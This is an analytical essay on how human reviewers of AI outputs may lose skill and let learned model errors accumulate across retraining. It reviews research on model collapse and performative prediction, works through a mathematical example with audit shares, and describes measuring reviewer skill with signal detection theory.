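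The projection also assumes that each new model fully matches the decisions it learns from. In an appendix, Sühr and colleagues relax this assumption by tilting the 45-degree line. If each model reached only 95 per cent of the quality of its training labels, then based on the straight line through the two results, the model would be at about 87 per cent and the final decisions at about 92 per cent. People would make up most of the shortfall, as long as they were still able to.

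The screen showed participants the value of both their own load and the model's, an advantage reviewers rarely have, yet some still submitted the worse one. Always submitting the better load would have raised the curve, but a firm can do this only if it can tell which answer is better. An accountant choosing between two categories for an invoice has no such values to compare.

### Why the firm's score can mislead

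A firm that does not know the right answers often scores its model by how frequently it agrees with reviewers. Sühr and colleagues give the example of a healthcare company that trains a model on doctors' diagnoses and then tests it against new diagnoses by the same doctors. Every disagreement counts as a model error, so the score falls just as much when a doctor replaces a right diagnosis with a wrong one as when a doctor corrects the model.

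In the simple version of the curve, reviewers change a share s(1 − p) + w p of the answers. If 90 per cent of the model's answers are right and reviewers have a skill of 0.8, they change 9.8 per cent of the answers, and the model scores 90.2 per cent. If their skill drops to 0.1, they change 2.8 per cent, and the model scores 97.2 per cent. The score rises by seven points although the model is no better, and the next version will be worse.

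Firms can't rely on the score to warn them at a crossing either, because quality stays constant whether the crossing is high or low. Sühr and colleagues therefore advise firms to have outside experts confirm diagnoses or to follow up patients, and at a minimum to train only on decisions they have good reason to trust.

Knowing only some of the true outcomes can also cause errors. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, study firms that learn the outcome only for cases they accept, as a lender learns whether approved applicants repay but not whether rejected ones would have. They show that retraining only on accepted cases can mislead the model and undermine the usual guarantees that it will settle. A firm that checks only its reviewers' corrections has a similar problem, because the errors it most needs to find are in what the reviewers approved.

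### When retraining settles

The guarantees come from performative prediction, the study of models that change the data they later learn from. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) sets out the standard result that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if the model's influence on the data is small enough. The limit on that influence is γ/β, where γ measures how sharply the training loss curves around its minimum and β measures how quickly the slope of the loss can change.

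This guarantees that the process settles, but not that it settles on a good outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, makes the same point about Sühr and colleagues' model.

Retraining can settle even when the model has a strong influence, as Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves for labels with a part that does not depend on the model. The time people spend watching a video, for example, depends partly on its quality and partly on how prominently the platform displays it, which follows the model's own prediction. In the simplest case,

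new model = α × independent signal + β × old model

where β now stands for the strength of the model's influence. If α is 0.1 and β is 0.9, the model still ends up matching the independent signal. Each retraining removes a tenth of the remaining gap, so about a third is left after ten rounds. If β is 1 or more, this process no longer converges on its own. The developer can penalise large predictions or rescale them after each round, and retraining then recovers which videos are better than others, but not by how much.

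For reviewed labels, the independent part is the reviewers' own judgement. If they stop exercising it, α falls to zero and each new model copies the old one. If they keep exercising it but judge wrongly, retraining converges on their mistakes. Hardt also analyses signals that change over time, and shows that if the signal settles, the model converges to the same point. But in this theory the model does not affect the signal, so the theory cannot describe reviewers who lose skill by relying on the model.

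Labels checked against an outside source of truth don't have this weakness. If a tenth of each new training set is made up of these audited labels and the rest repeats the model's answers, the error shrinks by a tenth each round and falls to a tenth of its original size after 22 rounds. This assumes that each model learns only from the latest data. If the firm keeps all its old data, the old errors stay in the training set and the error shrinks much more slowly. In the long run, halving the error again takes about a thousand times as many rounds in total.

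### A threshold that is only a steep slope

Wu and colleagues let human ability change as well. They use three quantities: human cognition H, the quality of shared data Q, and model capability M. With r for the degree of offloading, and leaving out constant outside inputs such as education, their equations are

dH/dt = k₁(1 − r) − k₂ r H

dQ/dt = k₃ H − k₄ r M

dM/dt = k₅ Q − k₆ r M

where the k's are positive constants. People gain ability when they do the work themselves and lose it when they offload. Their ability improves the data, and good data improves the model. Heavy use of the model degrades both the data and the model itself.

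Wu and colleagues report a critical level of offloading at which the good equilibrium loses stability and the system moves to a degenerate one. They describe this as a transcritical bifurcation, in which two equilibria meet and exchange stability. The printed equations cannot produce one, because when r is constant, every term is either a constant or a constant multiple of H, Q or M. The system is therefore linear, and it has exactly one equilibrium for any r above zero.

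That equilibrium is also always stable. A disturbance to H dies out at the rate k₂ r. For Q and M, stability depends on two numbers calculated from the coefficients. The trace must be negative, and here it is −k₆ r. The determinant must be positive, and here it is k₄ k₅ r. Both conditions hold at every positive level of offloading.

The equilibrium moves as offloading increases, but it doesn't disappear. Human cognition settles at k₁(1 − r) / (k₂ r). If k₁ and k₂ are equal, this gives 9 when r is 0.1, 4 when it is 0.2, 1 when it is 0.5 and 0.25 when it is 0.8. The curve falls steeply at first and then flattens. Wu and colleagues place their threshold where the slope of the curve for data quality changes most, so it marks a steep part of that curve and not a loss of stability.

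In these equations, reducing offloading to its former level restores human cognition, data quality and model capability, however far they have fallen, so there is no hysteresis. Similarly, if offloading is low but not zero in the simulation that seems to show unlimited improvement, H is rising very slowly toward a high equilibrium, and a short run ends before it levels off.

If offloading depended on human and model ability instead of being set by hand, the system would be nonlinear and could have a genuine threshold. Wu and colleagues present their equations as a conceptual framework, not a validated model of human cognition.

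### An archive that people and AI share

The web model by Nettasinghe and Zhao has five linked quantities: the size of a shared archive, its quality, the AI's skill, human skill and the number of questions people ask the AI. People and the AI both learn from the archive and add to it. A gate, which stands for editors and moderators, admits only some of the AI's contributions.

Although the paper warns that less skilled people will make worse contributions, its quality equation leaves this effect out. Skill affects only how much people contribute. Their contributions pull the archive towards a fixed quality, 0.95 in the simulations, however skilled they are. Reviewers who lose skill, by contrast, are likely to approve as many items as before but with more errors among them.

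A related problem is that the share of AI content the gate admits depends only on the content's accuracy, so the moderators never get worse at telling good content from bad. To represent reviewers, the modeller would have to make the gate less selective as their skill falls.

In the nine main simulations, the AI's accuracy also cannot exceed about 0.73, even with a perfect archive. AI contributions are therefore always worse than human ones, and the finding that they dilute the archive follows from this choice of parameter values. A more accurate AI could improve the archive instead.

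In the worst of these simulations, the AI supplies most of the new content and people learn mainly from it. Archive quality, human skill and AI skill all decline. Nettasinghe and Zhao report that a stricter gate prevents the collapse, but the run with the stricter gate also has five times the rate of human contributions and a lower rate of AI contributions, so it doesn't isolate the gate's effect. In that run, the gate's threshold is an accuracy of 0.8, higher than the AI can reach, and the gate never admits more than about a third of the AI's output.

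All nine simulations start from the same state but use different parameters. They show that the outcome depends on the parameters, but not that the same parameters can lead to either a good or a bad outcome. Testing for two basins would require runs with the same parameters and different starting states.

Nettasinghe and Zhao also fit the archive-size equation, one of the five, to Wikipedia data from the 33 months before and the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The coefficient for human contributions falls from 0.70 to 0.22, and the one for AI contributions rises from almost zero to 0.96. The inputs are counts of new pages, active editors and page views. The researchers use page views as a proxy for demand for AI answers, so they infer the AI's contribution without identifying any AI-written pages. They call the fit a proof of concept, not a causal test or a validation of the whole model.

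A fall in AI quality does not by itself create two stable outcomes. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) assumes that the AI gets worse as more people use it, while people keep their skill and choose whatever gives them the highest payoff. Each set of parameters then has exactly one stable equilibrium. With one set of the paper's parameter values, half of the people end up using the AI, and the average payoff falls from 2.5 without AI to 2.25 with it. Everyone is worse off, but the decline stops because people notice the poorer results and go back to doing the work themselves. Reviewers who have lost the skill to notice errors would not stop the decline in this way.

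### Counting the same evidence twice

Beliefs can go wrong even if nobody loses any skill. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) model one AI and N − 1 people who all estimate the same unknown number. Each person keeps taking noisy measurements and tells the AI their current estimate and how confident they are. The AI combines these reports and sends the result back to everyone.

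People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already contains what they told it. They count their own evidence twice and become too confident. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence and passes it on to everyone again.

Two numbers determine whether this echo fades. The AI gives each person's stated confidence a weight of λ1, and each person gives the AI's stated confidence a weight of λ2. One unit of confidence in the AI's answer adds λ2 units to each person's confidence. The AI takes back λ1 of each addition, so the amount that returns after one trip round the loop is

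(N − 1) λ1 λ2

With 100 people and both weights at 0.09, the product of the two weights and the number of people is 0.81. Each echo is smaller than the last, and the original unit ends up counting about five times. People become overconfident, but new measurements still bring them to the truth. With both weights at 0.11, the product is 1.21, and each echo is larger than the last. Confidence from echoes then grows exponentially, while real evidence accumulates at a steady rate. New measurements soon count for almost nothing, and everyone's estimate stays at a value that depends largely on the earliest measurements.

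Qiu and colleagues prove that when the product exceeds 1, the shared belief almost certainly never reaches the exact truth, but they do not prove that it ends up far from it. If the early measurements were good, the final error might be too small to matter.

Whether having many users makes the condition easy to meet depends on how the AI combines their reports. If it averages them, each person's weight shrinks as the group grows. With λ1 equal to 1/(N − 1), the product is λ2, so beliefs lock in only if people trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to give each individual less weight in a larger group.

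The model leaves out changes in human ability, since the measurements stay equally accurate throughout. It also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns independently of people, which the researchers recognise can both work against lock-in. The basic version keeps trust constant, and an extension allows it to change slowly. The main lesson for reviewers is that agreement between an AI and the people who trained it is not independent confirmation. If an accountant checks a proposed category against last year's approvals, both may contain the same error.

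The evidence from real use is weaker than the mathematics. Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 chatbot conversations for changes in the variety of ideas in users' messages. On moral, political and religious topics, variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. By the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three model updates they could test. They call this early-stage evidence because other changes over time could explain it. A loss of variety also doesn't necessarily mean a rise in error, since people can converge on a correct belief.

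### Experiments with simulated feedback

In *The Anti-Ouroboros Effect*, Adapala (2025) tested a loop in which a worsening model leads to worse feedback, which makes the next model worse. In the first experiment, a simple program classified handwritten digits and retrained on simulated feedback for ten rounds. Its accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.57, and feedback quality fell too.

In a second version, the program looked up similar digits with known correct labels to stop errors from spreading, and accuracy ended at 0.946. Keeping four competing classifiers and breeding new ones from the best two did not help, and accuracy ended at 0.54. Access to correct labels mattered far more than variety among the models.

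The other experiment used Gemma 2B, a small language model that wrote summaries of scientific articles and retrained on them for five rounds. Each round produced 100 summaries. One version trained on all of them, another on a random selection, and a third mainly on those that passed an automatic quality filter. Adapala tested the models on 50 articles set aside for this purpose, scored their summaries by word overlap with reference summaries, and repeated the experiment three times.

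All versions started at 0.1746. The unfiltered model fell to 0.1684 and the randomly filtered one to 0.1672, while the quality-filtered one finished back at 0.1746. The paper reports a 6.6 per cent gain for the quality-filtered model because it measures that model from 0.1638, its score after a drop in the first round, and the other two from the original 0.1746. Two other automatic measures rose slightly above their starting values. The result supports the claim that filtering prevented a decline, but it is weak evidence that filtering reversed one.

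Neither loop included human review. Two people rated 30 of the final summaries and scored those from the filtered model higher for factual accuracy, at 4.5 against 3.8 out of 5, but their ratings were not used in training. The experiment also covers only one small model and one task.

It is unclear how much the filter itself deteriorated. Adapala intended it to have a small chance of accepting a bad summary, with that chance growing as the model got worse. The printed formula sets this chance at 1 minus the model's recent average score. With scores near 0.17, the filter would accept about 83 per cent of bad summaries, so either the formula is wrong or the filter was very weak.

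The filter also scored summaries by their overlap with reference texts, a standard the model could not change. Stored correct labels served the same purpose for the digit program that stayed accurate. Reviewers who learn what is normal from the model's past outputs have no such standard unless someone gives them one.

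## Joining the two equations: a worked example with all three outcomes

In the small model below, reviewers lose skill when they find little to correct, and the AI model learns the errors they miss. A model of the whole loop needs both effects. The parameters are invented for illustration, and the model doesn't describe any real organisation.

### The equations

Skill follows the simple rule in which beginners learn fastest:

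ds/dt = αu(1 − s) − δ(1 − u)s

Effort, u, is the share of judging that reviewers do themselves, so reliance is 1 − u. The speed of learning is α and the speed of forgetting is δ, so the learning-to-loss ratio is α/δ.

Effort depends on how often reviewers find something wrong:

u = v² / (k² + v²), with v = sε(1 − h)

The constant k is the caught-error rate at which effort is one half. If k is 2 per cent, reviewers who find errors in 1 per cent of outputs do a fifth of the judging, and those who find errors in 4 per cent do four fifths. The equation includes the factor 1 − h because new errors can only occur in outputs that are not already wrong in a way the model has learned.

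After each retraining, hidden error becomes

(1 − a)[h + (1 − s)ε(1 − h)]

The bracket adds the hidden errors the model already had to the new errors that reviewers missed. Auditors correct a share *a* of this total, and the next model reproduces the rest. Suppose a model with no hidden errors makes 25 new errors in 1,000 outputs. Reviewers with a skill of 0.8 catch 20 and miss 5. If auditors check a quarter of the labels, they correct 1.25 of the missed errors on average, and the next model has 3.75 hidden errors per 1,000 outputs.

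The results depend on several simplifications. The rate of new errors stays constant, reviewers never change a right answer to a wrong one, and auditors are never wrong. The next model copies every wrong label it receives, and it learns only from the latest batch, as Sühr and colleagues also assume. Using only the latest batch is a pessimistic assumption. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) summarises earlier findings that models trained repeatedly on their own output can degrade without limit if each round replaces the old data, but that the damage stays bounded if the developer keeps the old data.

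### Skill when auditors check everything

If auditors check every label, h stays at zero and only skill can change. Skill stands still when practice and forgetting balance:

αu(1 − s) = δ(1 − u)s

Dividing both sides by δ(1 − u) leaves u/(1 − u) on the left, and for this effort curve u/(1 − u) equals v²/k², or s²ε²/k². The condition becomes

Gs²(1 − s) = s, with G = (α/δ)(ε/k)²

One solution is s = 0. The others satisfy

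Gs(1 − s) = 1

The product s(1 − s) is at most one quarter, reached at s = 0.5. No positive level of skill can sustain itself if G is below 4, but two levels can if G is above 4. Skill rises between these two levels and falls outside them, so the upper one is stable and the lower one is the boundary between two basins.

Suppose people learn four times as fast as they forget (α/δ = 4), k is 2 per cent, and the model makes new errors in 2.5 per cent of its outputs. Then G is 6.25 and s(1 − s) must equal 0.16, which gives a stable skill of 0.8 and an unstable one of 0.2. At a skill of 0.8, reviewers find errors in 2 per cent of outputs, do half the judging, and gain as much skill from practice as they lose from disuse.

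The state with no skill is also stable for all parameter values. When skill is very low, halving it cuts the gain from practice to a quarter but only halves the loss from forgetting. At a skill of 0.01, the loss from forgetting is about sixteen times the gain from practice.

### How a better model can tip its reviewers

G contains the square of the model's error rate, so it falls quickly as the model improves. At an error rate of 2 per cent, G is exactly 4, and the stable and unstable levels meet at a skill of 0.5. Below 2 per cent, neither level exists. Mathematicians call this a saddle-node bifurcation. Jolakoski and colleagues find the same kind of threshold as machine capacity increases in their model of reasoning and knowledge. Here a better AI can remove the high-skill state altogether, whereas in Huang and Vishnoi's model it only shrinks the high-skill basin.

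If the firm releases a model with a new-error rate of 1.8 per cent, results improve at first. Reviewers with a skill of 0.8 now miss errors in 0.36 per cent of outputs, down from 0.5 per cent. But they also find less to correct, so they leave more of the judging to the model, and their skill begins to fall. When it eventually reaches zero, they miss all of the model's errors. Even though the model is better, 1.8 per cent of approved outputs are then wrong, more than three times the share before the release. A model with an error rate below 0.5 per cent would have left the firm better off even with no skilled reviewers.

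The fall is slow because practice still makes up for most of the forgetting. Skill takes about six times 1/δ to fall from 0.8 to 0.2, where 1/δ is the time in which an unused skill would shrink to 37 per cent of its starting level. Frigerio and colleagues cite studies that imply half-lives of weeks to months for unused cognitive skills. With a half-life of three months, the decline would take a little over two years. Reviewers would recover if the old error rate returned while their skill was still above 0.2, but if it returned later their skill would keep falling, which is an example of hysteresis.

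### What the audited share changes

When auditors check only some labels, hidden error builds up until they remove as much of it as reviewers let in. At that point

h / (1 − h) = q(1 − s), with q = ε(1 − a)/a

If reviewers caught nothing, the model's ratio of hidden errors to all other outputs would reach a value q. This value is 0.075 when auditors check a quarter of the labels and 0.475 when they check a twentieth.

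Hidden errors also reduce practice, because reviewers cannot find new errors in outputs that are already wrong in a learned way. The condition for skill to stand still is now G(1 − h)²s(1 − s) = 1. Substituting for h gives

Gs(1 − s) = [1 + q(1 − s)]²

This is a quadratic equation in 1 − s, and it has real solutions only if

G ≥ 4(1 + q)

With G at 6.25, q can be at most 0.5625, so auditors must check at least 4.3 per cent of the labels. Below that share, the system has no stable state with skilled reviewers.

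The table shows where the model settles. Every row uses the same reviewers and the same 2.5 per cent rate of new errors.

| Audited share | Stable skill | Unstable skill | Total error | Caught-error rate | Total error if skill collapses | Outcome from a skilled start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.5% | stable oversight |
| 25% | 0.79 | 0.23 | 4.0% | 1.9% | 9.3% | stable oversight |
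| 10% | 0.77 | 0.31 | 7.3% | 1.8% | 20% | moderate drift |
| 5% | 0.70 | 0.48 | 14.5% | 1.5% | 34% | slow undetected drift |
| 2% | none | none | no skilled state | no skilled state | 56% | drift, then runaway entrenchment |

If skill adjusts quickly and the audited share is 5 per cent, total error rises from 2.5 per cent to about 9 per cent after 20 retrainings and 12 per cent after 40, approaching 14.5 per cent. Meanwhile, the caught-error rate falls from 2.0 towards 1.5 per cent.

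Lost skill causes only part of this drift. If reviewers kept their skill at 0.8, total error would still rise to 11 per cent, because they would miss a fifth of new errors in every round and auditors would remove too few of the accumulated ones. An organisation could therefore have serious drift without any loss of skill, and testing its reviewers would not reveal it.

The 5 per cent row is also close to a threshold. If the rate of new errors fell from 2.5 to 2.4 per cent, G would be 5.76, below the minimum of 5.82 that the condition above would then require. This barely noticeable improvement in the model would remove the skilled state. If a quarter of the labels were audited, the skilled state would last until the rate fell to about 2.06 per cent.

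The audited share resembles the fresh real data that developers mix into AI-generated training sets. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* cites a proof by Bertrand and colleagues that retraining on this mix is stable if the share of real data is large enough and the first model is close enough to the truth. For review to be stable, the reviewers must also start with enough skill.

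### Forty-seven quiet rounds

Suppose that auditors check only 2 per cent of the labels, the model starts with no hidden error, and skill adjusts fully between retrainings.

| Retrainings so far | Total error | Reviewer skill | Caught-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 0.80 | 2.0% |
| 10 | 7.0% | 0.77 | 1.8% |
| 20 | 11.2% | 0.74 | 1.7% |
| 30 | 15.0% | 0.70 | 1.5% |
| 40 | 18.8% | 0.64 | 1.3% |
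| 47 | 21.7% | 0.54 | 1.1% |

With monthly retraining, this takes almost four years. The 48th retraining pushes hidden error above 20 per cent, where G(1 − h)² drops below 4. Reviewers then find too few new errors to keep in practice, and their skill falls to zero. Another fifty retrainings bring total error to about 53 per cent, and it eventually settles at 56 per cent. The caught-error rate, the only measure managers normally see, goes to zero, so the model appears to make no errors.

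If skill adjusted more slowly, it would last past the 48th retraining, but the final state would be the same. The speeds of learning and retraining determine when the collapse comes, but whether a skilled equilibrium exists depends only on α/δ, ε, k and a.

Removing the cause does not undo the collapse. If auditors start checking 25 per cent of the labels, total error falls to 9.3 per cent, but skill stays at zero. Training the reviewers alone would not be enough either, because as long as hidden error is above 20 per cent, even fully skilled reviewers would find too little to correct and would lose their skill again.

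The firm will miss this decline only if it corrects the wrong labels its auditors find without counting them. By the 47th round, about 21 per cent of the labels that reach the auditors are wrong, compared with 0.5 per cent at the start. If the auditors check 20 of every 1,000 labels, they will find about four wrong ones each time.

### If reviewers can see what the model has learned

The model assumes that routine review never catches a learned error. Suppose instead that reviewers catch learned errors as easily as new ones, and that nobody audits any labels. The next model then learns only the share 1 − s of all current errors that reviewers missed. Total error settles at

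ε / [s + ε(1 − s)]

which is close to ε/s. Once it has settled, reviewers remove errors at about the rate at which new ones arise, so the caught-error rate stays close to ε however skilled they are. That keeps them practising, and skill settles at 0.86, with total error at 2.9 per cent. Under the original assumption, a model without audits would accumulate hidden errors until nearly all its outputs were wrong.

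The basin that leads to collapse almost vanishes as well. If skill dropped to 0.2, errors would build up towards 11 per cent of outputs. Reviewers would find something wrong in 2.3 per cent of outputs, more than they normally need to stay in practice, and their skill would recover. The boundary between recovery and collapse lies at a skill of about 0.0001, provided the firm retrains several times in the period over which an unused skill fades. If skill fades much faster than that, reviewers could still lose it before they notice the growing number of errors.

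An intermediate case is probably more realistic. If learned errors are a tenth as easy to catch as new ones, and there is again no auditing, skill settles at 0.85 and total error at 6.6 per cent. The skilled state persists until learned errors are only 1.6 per cent as easy to catch as new ones, though by then half of the outputs are wrong. So even a weak ability to recognise learned errors can prevent a collapse of skill, but reviewers need a stronger ability to keep total error low.

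Studies of automated checks suggest that errors are hard to detect once a model has learned them. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examined 400,000 labelled documents with frequent and consistent labelling errors. A model trained on them learns the wrong convention and becomes confident in it, so software that looks for disagreement between the model and the labels misses many of the errors. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) studied image classifiers. Once a model had learned the wrong labels, checks based on its predictions and related signals estimated that 0 to 6 per cent of labels were wrong, when the true figure was between 8 and 58 per cent.

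Both studies also found ways to uncover such errors. In the RVL-CDIP audit, people applied written label criteria. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* describes a test that uses the trained model's internals and needs no clean labels. On one set of noisy human labels, it ranked a wrong label as more suspicious than a right one in 94 to 96 per cent of random pairs, compared with 73 to 76 per cent for standard measures.

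Neither study measured how well ordinary reviewers notice learned errors. The same firm could resemble either version of the model, depending on whether its reviewers consult the accounting rules or last year's approvals.

Even in the favourable version, reviewers can correct only what they recognise as wrong. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) shows this in linear regression experiments, where a verifier filters a model's output before it becomes training data. With a suitable verifier, repeated retraining avoids collapse and moves the model towards the verifier's knowledge. The 2.9 per cent therefore excludes errors that come from false beliefs the reviewers share.

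### How much depends on the effort curve

The square in the formula for effort was another free choice. It makes the formula the n = 2 case of the Hill function, u = vⁿ/(kⁿ + vⁿ), where a larger n makes the curve steeper around k. *Ultrasensitive response motifs* (Zhang, Bhattacharya and Andersen, 2013) describes the Hill function as a common approximation for S-shaped responses in cells. In the paper's example of two genes that activate each other, the system has one stable state when n is 1 and two when n is 3 or 5. Positive feedback can produce two stable states only if at least one part of the loop responds more than proportionally to its input.

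In the worked example, reviewers at the skilled state find errors at exactly the rate k, where every Hill curve gives an effort of one half. All the curves therefore keep skill at 0.8 when auditors check every label, which allows a clean comparison between them. A firm that observed its reviewers only in that state could not tell the curves apart.

Curves can be matched in slope as well as value. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), a study of how AI-written research and peer review influence each other, replaces a straight line with two curves that have the same value and slope at one point, then runs each version from two starting states. The last row of the next table applies this method to effort, using a logistic curve, u = 1/(1 + e^(2 − 2v/k)), that matches the original in value and slope at k. With this curve, unlike the Hill curves, reviewers still do 12 per cent of the judging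 when they find nothing.

| Effort curve | Skill below which reviewers collapse, all labels audited | New-error rate at which skill disappears, all labels audited | Audited share at which skill disappears, 2.5% new errors | Total error with 5% audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill, n = 1 | none | 0.5%, gradually | 0.6%, gradually | 11.8% |
| Hill, n = 2 (original) | 0.20 | 2.0%, suddenly | 4.3%, suddenly | 14.5% |
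| Hill, n = 3 | 0.51 | 2.4%, suddenly | 13.7%, suddenly | 34%, after collapse |
| Logistic | none | never | never | 13.4% |

With n = 1, a better model lowers skill smoothly, and a worse one restores it. With the logistic curve, the remaining effort keeps skill above 0.35 at any model error rate. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar effect in cells, where enough background activity can cancel the amplification even though the curve still looks S-shaped. Whether skill recovers or collapses here depends on what reviewers do when they find almost nothing, a situation the firm has not yet observed while its reviewers are still skilled.

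Drift is much less sensitive to the curve. With 5 per cent of labels audited, total error rises to at least 11.8 per cent under all four curves. With 2 per cent audited, it reaches about 26 per cent with n = 1 and 35 per cent with the logistic curve, although reviewers keep skills of about 0.74 and 0.59 respectively. The conclusion that a small audited share allows a large hidden error therefore does not depend on these choices about effort. Whether skill then collapses depends on them, as do the audited shares of 4.3 and 13.7 per cent, so those shares should not serve as targets for a real firm.

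Ecologists have long had this problem with equations for how animals feed. *Community response to enrichment is highly sensitive to model structure* compares several nearly indistinguishable feeding curves and finds that the amount of extra food needed to destabilise a community depends critically on the choice of curve. In *Bifurcation analysis of the predator–prey model with the Allee effect*, three curves produce the same possible regimes in the same arrangement, but the positions of the thresholds can differ considerably. The choice of effort curve can matter even more, since two of the four in the table remove the sudden threshold.

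Adamson and Morozov (2020) propose a measure of this uncertainty in *Identifying the sources of structural sensitivity in partially specified biological models*. They consider all the curves that fit within the error limits of the data and satisfy basic restrictions, such as always rising. If a proportion p of these curves makes an equilibrium stable, the equilibrium's sensitivity is 4p(1 − p). This is 0 when all or none of the curves make it stable, and 1 when half do.

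A rough version of this calculation can weight the four effort curves equally and assume every label is audited. At a new-error rate of 2.5 per cent, all four curves have a stable skilled state, so the score is 0. At 1.8 per cent, only two of them do, so the score is 1, and the model gives no information about whether skill will survive. A modeller who varied only the parameters of one curve would miss this disagreement between the curves.

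The other parts of the loop can also create a threshold. The bookkeeping platform in *Knowing What You Know* (2026) combines several reviewers' answers by majority vote. If three reviewers of skill s judge each item independently, the group catches an error with probability 3s² − 2s³. The group catches more errors than one reviewer when skill is above 0.5 and fewer when it is below, so its catch rate is an S-shaped function of skill. If effort follows the gradual curve with n = 1 but depends on how many errors the group catches, two stable states reappear, at skills of 0.82 and zero, with the boundary at about 0.08.

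Data from the same platform show why the model's numbers should not be applied directly to real platforms. Over six months, its bookkeepers confirmed 71 per cent of the AI's predictions and changed the other 29 per cent. They would be doing almost all of the judging themselves if k were 2 per cent, but their effort would be only one half, as in the worked example, if k were 29 per cent. The study also finds that reviewer quality does not vary with length of service. This gives no sign of decline, but the result would be the same if practice and forgetting had already reached a balance.

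### What is known about the shape of the curve

Studies of people searching for rare targets offer some evidence on the curve. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. About 1 per cent of the cases read in that period showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30 per cent of the inserted cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer, they missed 12 per cent of the cancers.

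If detection followed a Hill curve, these two results would imply an n of about 0.3, far below the values that produce a collapse. But this estimate uses detection in place of effort and the frequency of cancers in place of the caught-error rate, and the clinic differed from the laboratory in other ways. The radiologists also read the images themselves, whereas a reviewer with a proposed answer can approve it without looking.

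Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe a consistent finding that people miss rare targets mostly because they become stricter about what they report, not because they lose the ability to tell targets from other items. This supports putting the caught-error rate in the equation for effort instead of letting it reduce skill directly. But in some of the studies they review, rarity had this effect only when people received feedback on their accuracy. Reviewers who rarely learn what they missed might therefore respond less strongly to rarity than any of these curves assume.

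The lowest part of the curve matters most for collapse. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of trials from a smartphone game about airport security and found that detection fell with the logarithm of how often an item appeared. A logarithmic curve is steepest where targets are rarest, whereas the S-shaped curves with n = 2 or 3 flatten out there. The logarithmic pattern must break down at some very low frequency, because below it the predicted detection rate would be negative. If effort follows the same pattern and reaches zero while reviewers are still finding a few errors, a collapsed state exists. If effort levels off above zero, as in the logistic curve, reviewers always keep some skill.

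## Measuring how fast reviewers lose and regain skill

In the worked example, people learned four times as fast as they forgot. With every label audited and the other values unchanged, the skilled state disappears if they learn less than about 2.6 times as fast as they forget. To find out which side of such a threshold it is on, a firm has to measure how fast its reviewers lose skill without practice and regain it with practice. There is a workable way to measure the loss, but the evidence on its size conflicts, and there is very little data on the recovery.

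### Testing reviewers without the AI

Gan and Gan propose a method based on signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two kinds of case apart from their readiness to raise an alarm. The firm switches the AI off and gives reviewers a set of new cases, some faulty and some clean, for which someone has independently established the right answers. The firm cannot use last year's approvals as the answer key, because a reviewer who had picked up the model's mistakes would then score well. If natural errors are too rare, the firm can plant errors in cases it has already checked, but the result then applies only to the kinds of error it planted.

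The firm counts hits (faulty cases that the reviewer flags) and false alarms (clean cases that the reviewer flags). It needs both, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. The two rates give a sensitivity index called d′, or "d prime":

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50 per cent, 0.84 for 80 per cent and −1.64 for 5 per cent. A reviewer with a d′ of zero flags the same share of faulty cases as of clean ones.

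Suppose an accountant working without AI flags 80 of 100 wrongly categorised invoices and 5 of 100 correct ones. Her d′ is about 2.5. A colleague flags 90 of the wrong invoices but also 20 of the correct ones, which gives him a d′ of about 2.1. He catches more errors but is worse at distinguishing wrong invoices from correct ones.

If the first accountant became stricter and flagged only 1 correct invoice in 100, she would catch about 56 errors. Her measured skill (s) would fall from 0.80 to 0.56, even though her ability (d′) had not changed. A firm should therefore compare values of s only at the same false-alarm rate.

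Testing the same people with the AI shows how well they use it. Gan and Gan work with the square of d′ because the squares add when two sources of evidence are independent. In their numerical example, reviewers detect 50.0 per cent of errors without the AI and 91.1 per cent with it, at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The values of d′ squared are 2.71 and 8.96, so the AI contributes 6.25.

The firm then scores the AI alone on the same cases. If the AI's squared d′ is also 6.25, the reviewers are making full use of the AI. If the AI's value is higher, either the AI and the reviewers use some of the same evidence or the reviewers defer to the AI when they should not. Such deference causes a shortfall in the test with the AI, whereas lost skill lowers the score in the test without it.

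### From repeated tests to a rate of loss

Some of the unaided score would remain even if reviewers forgot all their training. In Gan and Gan's example, untrained people score 0.25, which leaves 2.46 for the skill that training and practice maintain. This trained part changes from one period to the next as follows:

next score = q × current score + gain from practice and training

The survival rate q is the share of trained skill that would remain after one period without practice. The firm repeats the test with new cases and records how much unaided work and training each reviewer has done. A regression then finds the values of q and the gain per unit of practice that best predict the later scores. If the tests are three periods apart, the coefficient on the earlier score estimates q³.

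Measurement noise biases this regression. A reviewer who did well partly by luck will probably score lower next time, and the regression counts that drop as lost skill. If luck accounts for half of the variation in scores between reviewers, the regression gives an estimate of about 0.4 when the true survival rate is 0.85.

Gan and Gan's remedy is to split the test cases into two halves and score each half. Luck in one half is unrelated to luck in the other, so only real differences in skill make the two scores vary together. The analyst then divides the covariance between the first half and the later test by the covariance between the two halves. Luck affects neither covariance on average, so the bias disappears.

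The tests also have to be large. With 100 faulty and 100 clean cases, d′ in this example has a standard error of about 0.25. Three quarters of the variance comes from the clean cases, because the firm sees only a handful of false alarms. Increasing the number of clean cases to 400 reduces the standard error to 0.16.

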